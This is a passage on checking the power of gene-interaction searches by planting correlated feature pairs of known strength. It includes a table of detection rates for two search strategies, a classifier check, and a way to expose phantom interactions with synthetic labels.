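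| Planted ρ | Filter first, then test pairs | Test all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | at most 0.06% | 98% |
| 0.6 | at most 0.06% | 74% |
| 0.5 | at most 0.06% | 29% |
| 0.4 | at most 0.06% | 5% |

The second analyst's null result is good evidence against a balanced pair with ρ of 0.7 or more, and says almost nothing about one with ρ of 0.4. The first analyst would almost certainly find none of 100 planted pairs at any strength, so that null result is no evidence about interaction-only signals. (Finding none in 100 attempts means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 per cent.)

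The analyst can check a classifier in the same way, by comparing its accuracy with a planted pair to its accuracy when ρ = 0. With 100 patients, 2,000 independent genes and ρ = 0.7, the quadratic kernel would reach only about 50.1 per cent accuracy, so its failure on the real labels would be very weak evidence that no such pair exists.

The planted features have no noisy copies elsewhere in the table, so the check can underestimate the chance of finding a real signal whose features have many such copies. The check also covers only one form of interaction, so testing whether the method can find a parity of three features, for example, requires planting triples of that kind.

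Shuffling the labels shows how often the search reports a false positive pair by chance, but it also destroys the main effects that cause phantom interactions. To test for those, the analyst can generate artificial labels from one real feature alone, delete that feature from the table and run the search. Any interaction it then reports is false.
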